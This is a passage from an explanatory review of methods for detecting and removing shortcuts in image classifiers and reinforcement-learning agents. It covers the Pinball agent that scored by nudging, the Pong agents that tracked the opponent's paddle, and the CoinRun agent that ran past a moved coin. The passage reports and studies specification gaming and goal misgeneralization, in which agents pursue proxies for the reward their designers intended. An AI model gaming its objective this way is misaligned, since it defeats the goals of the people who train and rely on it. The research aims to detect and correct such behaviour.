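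These results are impressive, but they come from an easy version of the problem. The tests used at most 15 inputs of each kind for the digits and 10 for the X-rays, so finding no false alarms is weak evidence that the false-alarm rate is low. When the researchers relaxed the threshold to flag more of the text cases, the method wrongly flagged 4.4% of shortcut-free inputs for the digits and 6.7% for the X-rays. Another method, InterSHAP, detected the shortcuts almost as well without generating edits, but it could not locate them.

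The reference set does not have to be free of shortcuts. Hasić and colleagues included four examples of each shortcut among 200 digit inputs or 100 X-rays. But the shortcut must be rare enough to look unusual, and they acknowledge that CMA may miss a common one. If the model relied on a hospital marker in a fifth of the reference cases, that reliance might look normal, and the user would need a reference set that someone had already checked for shortcuts.

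### Planting a shortcut at different rates

In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) varied how often a planted shortcut appeared. They gave each class a coloured block in a fixed position and trained a series of classifiers with the block on anywhere from none to all of the training images. The more common the block was, the more a classifier could rely on it instead of the picture's real content, so a good attribution method should show that content losing importance.

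The paper's own method, also called Hide and Seek, uses a model trained on images and text to find pictures that contain a named concept, such as "smiling". It locates the concept in each picture, hides that region and measures how much the classifier's output changes. This makes it closer to an intervention test than to a gradient map, although hiding a mouth also hides anything else in that region.

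Tokas and colleagues measured the average importance of 26 concepts in photographs of faces and 103 in photographs of everyday scenes. This average fell as the classifiers relied more on the block. Its correlation with how well the classifiers performed without the block was 0.85 for the faces and 0.82 for the scenes. For TCAV, the correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, neither statistically significant. However, Tokas and colleagues describe the experiment inconsistently, giving the number of planting rates as both 4 and 11 and describing the accuracy measure in two different ways.

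Hide and Seek can show that a classifier relies less on familiar concepts without anyone naming the coloured block, but it does not identify what the classifier relies on instead. The user must also list the concepts that ought to matter. Low importance is informative only when there is something to compare it with. The experiment had a classifier trained without the block, but someone auditing a single finished model would need a similar clean model for reference. The method also cannot measure the influence of lighting, because lighting is not confined to a region that can be hidden.

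## Shortcuts inherited from pretrained image models

Developers usually build an image classifier by taking a network that someone else has trained on a large image collection and adding a small classifier that uses its output. If the pretrained network responds strongly to the wrong features, every classifier built on it may have the same weakness. A news article from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, calls such networks a "single point of failure".

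Many pretrained networks learn without class labels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) looked for shortcuts in several of them. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025, but the figures below come from the preprint. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported Clever Hans effects in every anomaly detector it studied, although the 2024 study claims to be the first to show them in unsupervised learning.

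### Explaining why two images seem similar

An ordinary attribution map divides up the score for a class, and a network trained without labels has no such score. It turns an image x into a list of numbers Φ(x), known as a representation. To compare two images, one multiplies their lists number by number and adds up the products:

s = Σ_k Φ_k(x) · Φ_k(x′).

Kauffmann and colleagues explained this similarity with BiLRP, an extension of LRP. It applies LRP to each number in both representations, then gives every pair of pixels, p in one image and q in the other, the relevance

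R_pq = Σ_k R_p(Φ_k(x)) · R_q(Φ_k(x′)).

Suppose two X-rays have the representations (3, 1) and (2, 4), so their similarity is 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10. LRP attributes 2 of the 3 in the first X-ray to printed text and 1 to the lungs, and it attributes all of the 2 in the second X-ray to text. The pair "text and text" then contributes 2 × 2 = 4 to the similarity, and "lungs and text" contributes 1 × 2 = 2. If the 1 and the 4 come entirely from the lungs, "lungs and lungs" contributes 1 × 4 = 4. Text that both images contain therefore accounts for 4 of the 10.

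### COVID-19 again, and a logo on garbage trucks

PubMedCLIP is a medical version of OpenAI's CLIP that was trained further on radiology images and their captions. The original CLIP learned from images and accompanying texts on the internet. Its training makes the representation of an image similar to that of its text.

Kauffmann and colleagues combined NIH X-rays with the GitHub COVID-19 collection, much as DeGrave and colleagues had done, and trained a linear classifier on PubMedCLIP's representations. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It correctly classified all 45 NIH test images as negative but wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the 25 negative images from GitHub. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP represented pairs of COVID-positive X-rays as similar largely because both images contained text.

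The classifier's formula shows how it can inherit this fault. One can write its score for a new image x as

f(x) = Σ_i α_i · s(x, x_i) + θ,

where the x_i are the training images, s is the similarity, and α_i and θ are constants set in training. If two X-rays are similar because of their text, the text affects the diagnosis. But training can also choose the constants so that the effects of text largely cancel out. It had little reason to do so here, because annotations differed between the sources and therefore helped predict the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues' networks had learned to use annotations from similar data without PubMedCLIP, so this example does not show how much of the fault came from the pretrained model.

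Comparing several pretrained models on the same task is more informative. Kauffmann and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish from ImageNet. Some pictures of garbage trucks had a logo in the corner, and some kinds of fish often appeared in an angler's hands. They added a similar logo to every truck picture in the test set, and tested the fish classifiers separately on pictures with and without people. The table gives accuracy in percent.

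| Pretrained model | Trucks | Trucks, logo added | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The logo noticeably lowered accuracy only with CLIP. The CLIP classifier predicted "garbage truck" in 55.1% of its errors on these pictures, compared with less than 15% for the others. All four classifiers had the same opportunity to learn the logo, so the difference must come from the pretrained models. CLIP probably represents text so strongly because text often helps to match a picture with its caption.

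The evidence from the fish pictures is weaker. BiLRP showed that all three models trained without labels relied on people when comparing these pictures. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn by matching different crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle is an easy feature to match. But only the Barlow Twins classifier did worse on pictures with people than on those without.

### Anomaly scores and fine detail

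Factories use anomaly detectors to find defective products, usually training them only on pictures of flawless ones. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple detector that scores a new picture by roughly its squared distance to the nearest training pictures. The squared distance between two pictures is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. To explain the score, LRP first divides it among the training pictures, with the nearest receiving the most. It then divides each share among the pixels in proportion to their squared differences.

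The maps mostly highlighted the defects, with some relevance in the background. To find out what the background contributed, the researchers also divided the score by frequency, which separates broad patterns from fine detail. Suppose two neighbouring pixels differ from the training picture by 3 and 1, giving a squared distance of 9 + 1 = 10. These differences are the sum of a shared change, (2, 2), and a contrast, (1, −1). The shared change is the broad pattern and contributes 4 + 4 = 8 of the 10, while the remaining 2 comes from the contrast, which is the fine detail.

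Much of the background relevance came from fine detail, such as wood grain or the hairs of a toothbrush. The researchers then switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which smooths away such detail. Anomaly scores fell, so the detector missed 26% of defects instead of 4%, averaged over five products. Blurring all pictures, including those used for training, largely solved the problem. An ordinary attribution map could not have identified this cue, since fine detail is spread across the picture and overlaps with the defects.

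### Removing a direction from a hidden layer

To remove the shortcut, Kauffmann and colleagues deleted five of the feature maps in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text. Accuracy on trucks with the added logo rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original pictures did not fall. Deleting 20 maps instead of five lowered both accuracies to 81.2%. A repair to the pretrained model can benefit every classifier built on it, but it could also harm tasks that require reading text.

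*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) describes two versions of a more general method, Class Artifact Compensation. Both need images of one class, some with the unwanted cue and some without. The researchers found these images with SpRAy, which groups similar attribution maps.

The projective version works as follows:

1. Choose a hidden layer and record its activity for each image.
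2. Train a linear classifier to tell from this activity whether the cue is present. Its weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction v that represents the cue, as in TCAV.
3. Average the activity over the images without the cue. Call this average z.
4. Add a step after the chosen layer that replaces the activity a of every image with

h(a) = a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v.

This gives every image the amount of the cue found in an average clean image and leaves all other directions unchanged. For example, let v be (0.6, 0.8) and a be (5, 5), so that v·a = 7. If v·z is 2, the method subtracts 5 times v from a and gets (2, 1), which has an amount of 2 in the direction v.

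The projective version needs no retraining. The augmentative version adds the cue to training images of all classes, or to the model's hidden activations for those images, and continues training. The cue then no longer predicts one class. Similarly, varying a game's levels can stop an agent from relying on a fixed position.

### Shortcuts in ImageNet

Anders and colleagues first used SpRAy to search the VGG-16 network's attribution maps for suspicious groups across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They found watermarks on pictures of cartons, grey borders around mountain bikes, mannequin heads above stoles, and many pictures of the same computer-generated laptop with different patterns on its lid.

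A person still had to judge the groups. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct groups contained good examples, but the third contained bare male torsos, which the researchers considered a shortcut. Their ranking of classes also did not guarantee that a low-ranked class was free of shortcuts.

The test of the augmentative version added each cue to all the validation images and compared the repaired network with one that had received ordinary extra training. The repair clearly helped with Chinese characters printed across cartons. It also helped with the cutting pattern of jigsaw puzzles, though this pattern is arguably what makes a picture a jigsaw puzzle. The garbage-truck watermark had little effect on either network, even though it was bright in the original network's attribution maps. This is another reason to test a suspected shortcut before repairing it.

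### Band-aids and shirt collars

In ISIC 2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, colourful band-aids appear only beside melanocytic nevi, which are benign. A classifier that relied on the band-aids could mistake a cancer beside one for a harmless mole. Anders and colleagues trained a network that classified 82.15% of held-out images correctly, then applied the projective version of Class Artifact Compensation, which suppresses a learned shortcut without retraining the network.

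Adding the band-aid direction to the activity of a late layer for every image lowered the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.11 and raised that of "melanocytic nevus" from 0.51 to 0.94. With the repair in place, the probabilities were 0.96 and 0.52, almost the same as before the direction was added.

This recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used the same direction to add the cue and to remove it. They acknowledge this, and they also examined real photographs with band-aids. In three examples, the repair reduced the relevance of the band-aids and increased that of the moles. A stronger test would be to paste band-aids beside cancerous lesions and measure how many of the lesions the repaired network missed.

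The method did less well on a network that classified faces as male or female and used shirt collars as a sign of "male". The researchers estimated the collar direction from pictures of men, since few women in the data wore such collars. The direction also seems to have included uncovered ears. The repair did not reliably reduce the collar's relevance on pictures of women, and the network's overall accuracy fell.

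### Comparing methods of correction

Delzer and Bender compared five methods under difficult conditions, with little data and a very strong link between the cue and the class:

- the projective version of Class Artifact Compensation;
- a later version, RR-ClArC, which penalizes the network during training for being sensitive to the cue's direction;
- Group DRO, which trains for the best result on the group with the worst performance;
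- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer on a small balanced set;
- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which adds generated images to the training data.

The experiments used artificial and real images, including drawings of squares and photographs of faces with a watermark that was usually bolder on smiling people. Each dataset had one version with the cue distributed symmetrically across the classes and one with it distributed asymmetrically.

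Methods that use explanations generally did better than Group DRO and DFR, and CFKD improved performance most consistently. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so a comparison by other researchers would be useful.

All the methods except CFKD require labels showing which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender therefore tested these methods once with the correct labels and once with labels from SpRAy. They conclude that this requirement limits the methods in practice, because labelling by hand is often infeasible and SpRAy works poorly for complex cues and very small groups.

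### Correction with generated counterexamples

CFKD avoids these labels by generating images that change the classifier's prediction. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a blond-hair classifier trained on data with few blond men. A generator starts with a picture of a blond woman and changes it as little as possible until the classifier predicts "not blond". Sometimes the result is a blond man, which shows that the classifier is using gender as a shortcut. A teacher sees that the hair is still blond, and the picture is added to the training data with its original label. The classifier is then retrained, and the process repeats.

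The teacher only needs to know what blond hair looks like and does not have to suspect that the classifier relies on sex. CFKD thus combines the search for a shortcut with an intervention test. It can also reveal cues that attribution maps show poorly, such as an object's size or the absence of a feature.

Bender and colleagues report that CFKD did better than the alternatives on five datasets, including tissue slides from several hospitals and images of rat ovaries from a toxicity test. The advantage was greatest when data was scarce and the shortcuts were strong. But the method depends on a generator that produces convincing images and a teacher that judges them correctly. A human teacher may have to judge thousands of images. The artificial teachers they describe need extra information that a developer may not have, such as a model trained on data without the shortcut.

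CFKD also offers a way to choose between repaired models when the validation data contain the same shortcut. The researchers measure how often the teacher agrees that a generated image belongs to its new class. A classifier that still relies on sex to detect blond hair tends to score poorly on this measure.

### Shortcuts that remain after a repair

Delzer and Bender warn that a network may learn to use the cue again if developers retrain the layers before the projection, because those layers may represent the cue in a new direction that the projection does not remove. In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) propose removing the cue from the input instead. They describe each image as a sum of simple patterns, find the patterns responsible for the shortcut, and delete them. They argue that this prevents the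 shortcut from returning through another part of the network.

Removing one cue does not stop a network from using another. After Jouaiti and Ma equalized the loudness of their recordings, their classifier still worked on the parts without speech. Some carton pictures had two watermarks, and a repair aimed at one could leave the other. Delzer and Bender considered only one cue at a time, so their ranking does not show how well the methods handle several cues at once. Methods that balance groups also need more data as the number of cues grows. Two classes and one cue that is either present or absent make four groups, but three such cues make 16, and some may contain hardly any images.

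## Atari agents in Pinball, Breakout and Pong

Attribution methods also work on agents that play games from the screen image. Lapuschkin and colleagues, who also studied the copyright tag, applied LRP to networks playing Atari 2600 games, simple video games that researchers often use to test reinforcement learning. The maps suggested what the agents relied on in Pinball and Breakout. Other researchers have since tested claims of this kind by altering the games.

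### What a map of an agent explains

The agents were deep Q-networks, which take the last four frames of the game and output a Q-value for each possible action. The Q-value estimates the total future reward if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards. The trained agent chose the action with the highest Q-value 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. The same network therefore served as both value function and policy, and LRP divided its highest Q-value among the input pixels.

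A relevance map for a Q-value explains an estimate of future reward, which is not quite the same as explaining a choice. Suppose the Q-value is 10.2 for moving right and 10 for moving left. A gap in a wall contributes 6 to both, while the ball contributes 4.2 to the value for right and 4 to the value for left. The map for "right" would give the gap more relevance than the ball, although only the ball affects which way the agent moves. The difference matters in practice because Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a trained network's Q-values usually differed only slightly. In Breakout, they diverged mainly when a falling ball came near the paddle.

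### Scoring by nudging the pinball table

A pinball player normally uses two flippers to keep the ball from falling out at the bottom. The player can also nudge the table, but the game penalizes too much nudging as a "tilt". The trained agent played entirely by nudging and never caused a tilt. It first steered the ball through a pipe at the top right exactly four times, which earned an extra ball. It then moved the ball to another pipe at the top left and sent it through repeatedly, scoring each time.

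The attribution maps highlighted the ball and whichever pipe the agent was using, but not the flippers. While the agent was earning the extra ball, the maps also highlighted icons at the bottom of the screen that change with each pass through the pipe. After the fourth pass, the relevance moved from the icons to the left pipe.

This strategy is specification gaming rather than goal misgeneralization, because the agent maximized the reward it was given, the game's score, by a method the designers probably did not intend. On a real machine, a few strong shoves would probably cause a tilt, so the flaw is in the software's simulation of a pinball table. Lapuschkin and colleagues consider the strategy acceptable in an Atari game but warn that similar behaviour could be dangerous in fields such as medicine.

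The researchers argue that the maps made the strategy much easier to discover, because one game with maps was enough to see that the agent ignored the flippers, while an observer without them would have needed to watch many more. A log of the agent's commands would also have shown that it was not using the flippers, though the maps did prompt the researchers to look more closely at how it was playing. The maps were more useful for the icons, since the agent's movements don't reveal that it may be keeping count of its passes. Changing the icons during play would test whether it is.

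Pinball is weak evidence that attribution maps can reveal a proxy goal, because the agent's odd behaviour was already visible in the training game. A proxy goal is hardest to detect when the agent still behaves as intended.

### From the ball to the tunnel in Breakout

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball gets above the bricks and hits many of them without further help. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained six networks on the game and saved each one 200 times during training. They then made maps for all the saved networks on the same frames from a game played by a fully trained agent. This let them check whether a network responded to a tunnel before it could dig one.

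For each object they calculated

r = (relevance on the object / total relevance) × (area of the frame / area of the object).

An object that covers 2% of the frame and receives 6% of the relevance has a ratio r of 3. As the networks trained on Breakout, relevance rose first on the ball and a little later on the paddle. After about 40 of the 200 training stages, the networks began trying to dig tunnels, and relevance on the tunnel area rose until about stage 80. A smaller network learned to follow the ball, but its relevance on the tunnel area stayed low, and it played worse than a human.

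The order is plausible, because the ball's movement predicts an immediate change in the score, while a tunnel raises the score much later. But the result depends on the attribution method. In the researchers' gradient maps for the same six networks, the tunnel area never stood out, which they regard as a weakness of gradient maps. The agents did dig tunnels, so the LRP maps fit their behaviour, but the relevance could reflect a predicted high score rather than a decision to aim at the tunnel.

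The maps also helped explain a failure. With random actions switched off, one fully trained agent missed the ball while its paddle was partly hidden at the right edge. Relevance on the paddle dropped to almost nothing, and the agent kept choosing "right". Since the paddle could go no further, the image stopped changing and the agent never pressed the button for a new ball. The researchers think the agent had seen too few situations where the wall was almost cleared. The failure shows incompetence rather than pursuit of a proxy goal, much like that of the sphere-following agent that got stuck when its view was upside down.

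### Testing claims about what agents look at

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tried to test by experiment whether an agent really aims at tunnels, among other questions. They first reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that made 46 claims based on saliency maps of agents. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. For one of those three, Annasamy and Sycara (2019) suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized positions, so they placed an extra pellet beside its usual route. The agent left the pellet uneaten and repeated the moves it had made in training.

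Atrey and colleagues then trained their own agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a maze game with enemies to avoid. They turned three impressions from the maps into testable claims and tested them in versions of the games where they could move objects or change the score. For each claim, they made three kinds of map: gradient maps, maps made by blurring one small region at a time, and maps made by hiding one whole object at a time.

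The first claim was that the Breakout agent had learned to recognize a partly finished tunnel and aim at it. If so, the tunnel should be about equally salient wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, and the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern, so the maps depended on the tunnel's location. Lapuschkin and colleagues had measured relevance only for tunnels at the two edges of the wall, so the agent they studied could have been responding to tunnels in general or to those two places. However, Atrey and colleagues studied a different agent, did not use LRP, and measured changes in the maps rather than where the agent aimed.

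The second claim concerned the score displayed in Amidar, which was often as salient as the player's own character. Perhaps the agent used the score as a guide to where it should go next, since the game is deterministic and the score indicates how far the player has got. The researchers changed the displayed number in four ways:

- resetting it to zero every few steps;
- replacing it with a random number every few steps;
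- fixing it for the whole game;
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down.

The agent earned less reward, often because it died early, and the size of the loss depended on the change. But the score was almost as salient as in a normal game. With the object-hiding maps, the correlation between changes in reward and changes in salience was only 0.04 to 0.27.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that salience does not determine behaviour. That is fair, but the maps did correctly identify a possible shortcut. Changing a number that a good player could ignore made the agent play worse, so the agent did rely on it. The maps did not show how the agent used the number or which changes would harm its play most.

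The third claim was that enemies became more salient as they approached because the agent had learned to watch for nearby danger. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the object-hiding maps showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and its salience. The blurring maps showed a weak relationship in the expected direction, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. But when the researchers moved enemies closer or farther away, salience hardly changed with any method.

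Of the three claims, only the one about the score was supported, and only in part. Three claims about two games are too few to estimate how often such explanations are wrong, but the results justify the paper's advice to use saliency maps to find hypotheses and experiments to test them.

### The Pong agent that followed its opponent

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents had learned to rely on the opponent's paddle. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so the two are at nearly the same height. The researchers let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and measured a correlation of 0.996 between the two heights.

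An agent can therefore position its paddle by matching the height of either the ball or the opponent's paddle. Both methods almost always give the same position in ordinary play, so they earn about the same reward in training. The opponent's paddle may even be easier to follow, because the ball flickers on the screen.

Attribution maps of ordinary deep networks highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would probably conclude that the agent was tracking all the relevant objects. Delfosse and colleagues tested this by making the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The agents' scores fell to about the level of random play, even though the ball and the agent's own paddle looked the same as before.

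Hiding the opponent also makes the screen look unfamiliar, which could confuse a network in other ways. A second altered game keeps the opponent visible but stops it from moving after it returns the ball. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) explain that a program overwrites the opponent's height in the game's memory with its previous value whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. This breaks the correlation just when the agent needs to know where the ball is going. They report that performance falls in this version too, which is better evidence that the agents were using the opponent's position.

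The maps did highlight the opponent's paddle, but they did not show that the agent was using it as a substitute for the ball. Other maps of Pong had already aroused suspicion. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, quoted by Atrey and colleagues, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues noticed that their agent seemed to attend to little besides its own paddle, "not even the ball", and inferred that it had "overfit to the particular opponent". This was a good guess, but the survey lists no experiment that tested it.

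### Reading the fault from a decision tree

Delfosse and colleagues discovered the problem with a different kind of agent, which they call a SCoBot (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agent). It chooses an action in three steps:

1. It turns the screen into a list of objects with properties such as position and size.
2. It calculates relations between them, such as the vertical distance between the player's paddle and the ball.
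3. It passes these named quantities to a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

The researchers first train a small neural network to do the third step, then convert it into a tree. In one Pong position, the tree's move depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. A map can show that both paddles matter, but the tree also shows how the move depends on the distance between them.

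The researchers also corrected the fault by removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining. The new agent played well whether or not the opponent was visible. In ordinary Pong, where random play scored −20.7, the new agent scored 17.5 and the version that could use the opponent scored 17.2, so no one could have told from the usual score which agent had the shortcut.

A tree is readable only if people have chosen suitable concepts beforehand, and it can't reveal a cue that is missing from the list of concepts. The researchers also took almost perfect object positions from the game's memory, which is impossible with ordinary photographs. The tree describes only the SCoBot, so the evidence about the deep networks comes from the altered games.

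Delfosse and colleagues call the Pong case "goal misalignment", and *HackAtari* (2024), which introduced the altered games, treats goal misgeneralization as the name for shortcut learning in deep reinforcement learning. This usage is broader than the definition used by Langosco and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues, which requires the agent to stay competent. An agent that plays no better than chance does not meet that requirement. The Pong agents seem to have learned a poor way of locating the ball, and the results give no reason to think they were aiming at anything other than winning points.

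### Making the games easier

If an agent scores lower after a game is changed, the game may just have become harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore tested agents mainly on simplified games. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, all the cars stand still. The study covered 17 games and agents trained with several algorithms, and every type of agent did worse overall on the altered versions.

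They also recruited people online to play the original and one altered version of 15 games. People did better on the altered version of 13 games and worse on two. The deep networks' scores fell on most of the altered versions. Even IMPALA, the most robust deep agent, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games. Agents with SCoBot decision trees lost less than 30% in nine games, but they also struggled with many changes to the rules or movements.

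The comparison with people probably overstates the difference. The researchers chose these 15 versions partly because most agents did badly on them. People always played the original game first, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. They also know from everyday life that a stationary car is easier to avoid.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts, and that altering the game is the only way to expose them explicitly. The first conclusion goes beyond most of the evidence. A network may fail on a road full of parked cars because it never saw one in training, even if it hadn't relied on a wrong cue. The Pong evidence includes a specific cue, an explanation of why it worked, and a test that removed it, but a lower score alone provides none of these. Pong also counts against the second conclusion, because the decision tree had already pointed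 to the opponent's paddle before anyone hid it.

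## The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin

In CoinRun, the player runs and jumps through a two-dimensional level, from the left end to a coin at the right end, past enemies, buzzsaws and pits of lava. A program generates each level at random, so an agent cannot win by memorizing one route. Only the coin brings a reward. An agent that reliably gets it might be aiming for the coin, aiming for the end of the level, or running to the right.

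In 2020, Jacob Hilton and colleagues used an attribution method to study a network that played CoinRun well. A year later, other researchers tested how CoinRun agents behaved when the coin was moved. Together, these studies make CoinRun a fairly direct test of whether attribution can reveal a proxy goal while an agent still behaves as intended.

### Attribution from a hidden layer

The network takes one 64 by 64 pixel image at a time as input and has no memory. Its final layer has ten outputs, one for each of the policy's nine actions and one for the value function. All ten share the earlier layers. Because the only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin, the value function estimates the probability of getting it, discounted by 0.1% for every step the agent still has to take.

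Hilton and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to the value function, but they started from a hidden layer instead of the pixels. Let a be the activity of the third of the network's five convolutional layers, and let F(a) be the value that the rest of the network computes from it. The attribution of unit i is

φ_i = a_i × the average of ∂F/∂a_i at αa, as α runs from 0 to 1.

These attributions add up to F(a) − F(0), the difference between the network's estimate for this image and its estimate if all activity in the layer were zero.

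Units in a hidden layer can respond to a particular kind of object, so their attributions can suggest which objects matter as well as where they are. This layer has 32 channels, each of which records how strongly one visual pattern appears at each position. The researchers reduced them to a handful of features with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers by combining a few recurring patterns. They applied it to the attributions from a few thousand frames, so it favoured patterns that affected the value over patterns that were just common. They then looked at the image patches that activated each feature most strongly to work out what it detected.

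One display used four features: buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and a mixture of the agent and enemies moving right. Coins usually had positive attribution, meaning they raised the estimate of future reward, while enemies usually had negative attribution. One of the network's mistakes also supported the label "coin". A curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, looked like a coin, and the value estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single frame. The agent's behaviour did not change, though one frame may be too short for a change to show.

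Someone who saw these displays could easily conclude that the agent was trying to get the coin.

### Removing features from the network

Hilton and colleagues tested two of their feature labels by editing the network's weights to remove each feature's direction from the hidden layer's activity. Projective Class Artifact Compensation suppresses shortcuts in image classifiers in much the same way. The researchers removed the buzzsaw feature from one copy of the network and the feature for enemies moving left from another, then ran each copy on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had collided with when it failed. They also ran the original network on levels with invisible buzzsaws.

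| Network | Failed at a buzzsaw (%) | Failed at an enemy moving left (%) | Failed at an enemy moving right (%) | Other failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

This is strong evidence for the two labels. Each edit made the agent much worse at avoiding the corresponding hazard and had little effect on anything else. (Enemies can change direction, which may explain the rise from 0.12% to 0.97%.) The experiments also measured the agent's behavior, not only its estimate of future reward. But the agent with invisible buzzsaws failed far more often than the agent without the buzzsaw feature, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

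The researchers removed the agent's features for two hazards but not its feature for the coin. If they had removed the coin feature, an agent that needed to see the coin should have failed more often, unless it could recognize the end of the level another way.

### Clearer features from more varied levels

The features were easy to recognize only because the network had trained on many different levels. Hilton and colleagues trained more networks using seven different numbers of levels, between 100 and 100,000, with two networks for each number. Two researchers then judged how many of each network's eight features were interpretable, without being told how many levels it had trained on. The table gives averages for four of the seven numbers.

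| Training levels | New levels completed (%) | Features judged interpretable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 20.0 |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 14.4 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 68.1 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 | 83.8 |

A network trained on only 100 levels had a value estimate that rose smoothly as the agent advanced, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects. The network had probably memorized how many steps were left in each level.

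Based on such results, Hilton and colleagues proposed the diversity hypothesis, that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training situations vary enough at the same level of abstraction. In CoinRun, the arrangement of objects varied, and the layer with interpretable features was the one that located objects. The researchers consider the hypothesis highly unproven. The two judges often disagreed, could sometimes guess the number of levels from the smoothness of the value estimates, and stopped once the trend seemed clear.

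The training levels varied in almost everything except the coin's position. The game keeps the agent in the middle of the image, so a coin never appeared in the left half during training. The coin feature also responded strongly to a marker in the top left corner when the marker showed the agent running right at full speed. Training on many levels thus produced a feature that anyone would label "coin", even though the coin in those levels was always at the end of a run to the right.

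### Moving the coin

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own agent on 100,000 ordinary levels. They then tested it on new levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, picking the coin up only when it was in the way. The researchers first called this an "objective robustness failure". They published a revised version of the paper in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

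This was a different network from the one Hilton and colleagues had studied, so the maps and the failure might have been unrelated. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post about the same experiments, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) ran Hilton and colleagues' published 2020 network on levels with a moved coin. It too ignored the coin and carried on to the end. (jbkjr is Jack Koch's username.)

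The agent's score understates the failure. In their paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 altered levels. A program that ignored the screen and randomly alternated between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. The agent's small advantage could easily come from avoiding hazards. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it.

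Very little variety in training was enough to change this behaviour. Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of levels. A commenter on the forum post, adamShimi, noted that 2% cut the frequency of running past the coin to about a third. By Armstrong and colleagues' figures, an agent that ran right would miss the coin in about 41% of the altered levels, so with 2% of levels altered it would lose only about 0.8% of the total reward in training. Even this small loss was apparently enough for agents to learn about the coin. However, adamShimi added that the agents died or got stuck more often. He suggested that they had learned that running right was not enough but had not become good at the alternative.

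Shah and colleagues also reproduced the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins spread evenly over only the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

Koch and colleagues suspect that agents learn to run right because it is a simple rule for choosing actions. Which proxy an agent learns may be partly predictable. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) compared over 100 ways of training agents in mazes and found that the more salient features of the training goals most influenced what the agents later pursued.

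Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy, ACE, that requires no rewards from altered levels. It explores 50 such levels and constructs two reward functions that both fit the training data, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person then chooses between two images, each typical of one function. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. But ACE is proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check, and it requires levels in which the coin is already away from the right-hand end.

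### When behaviour counts as having a goal

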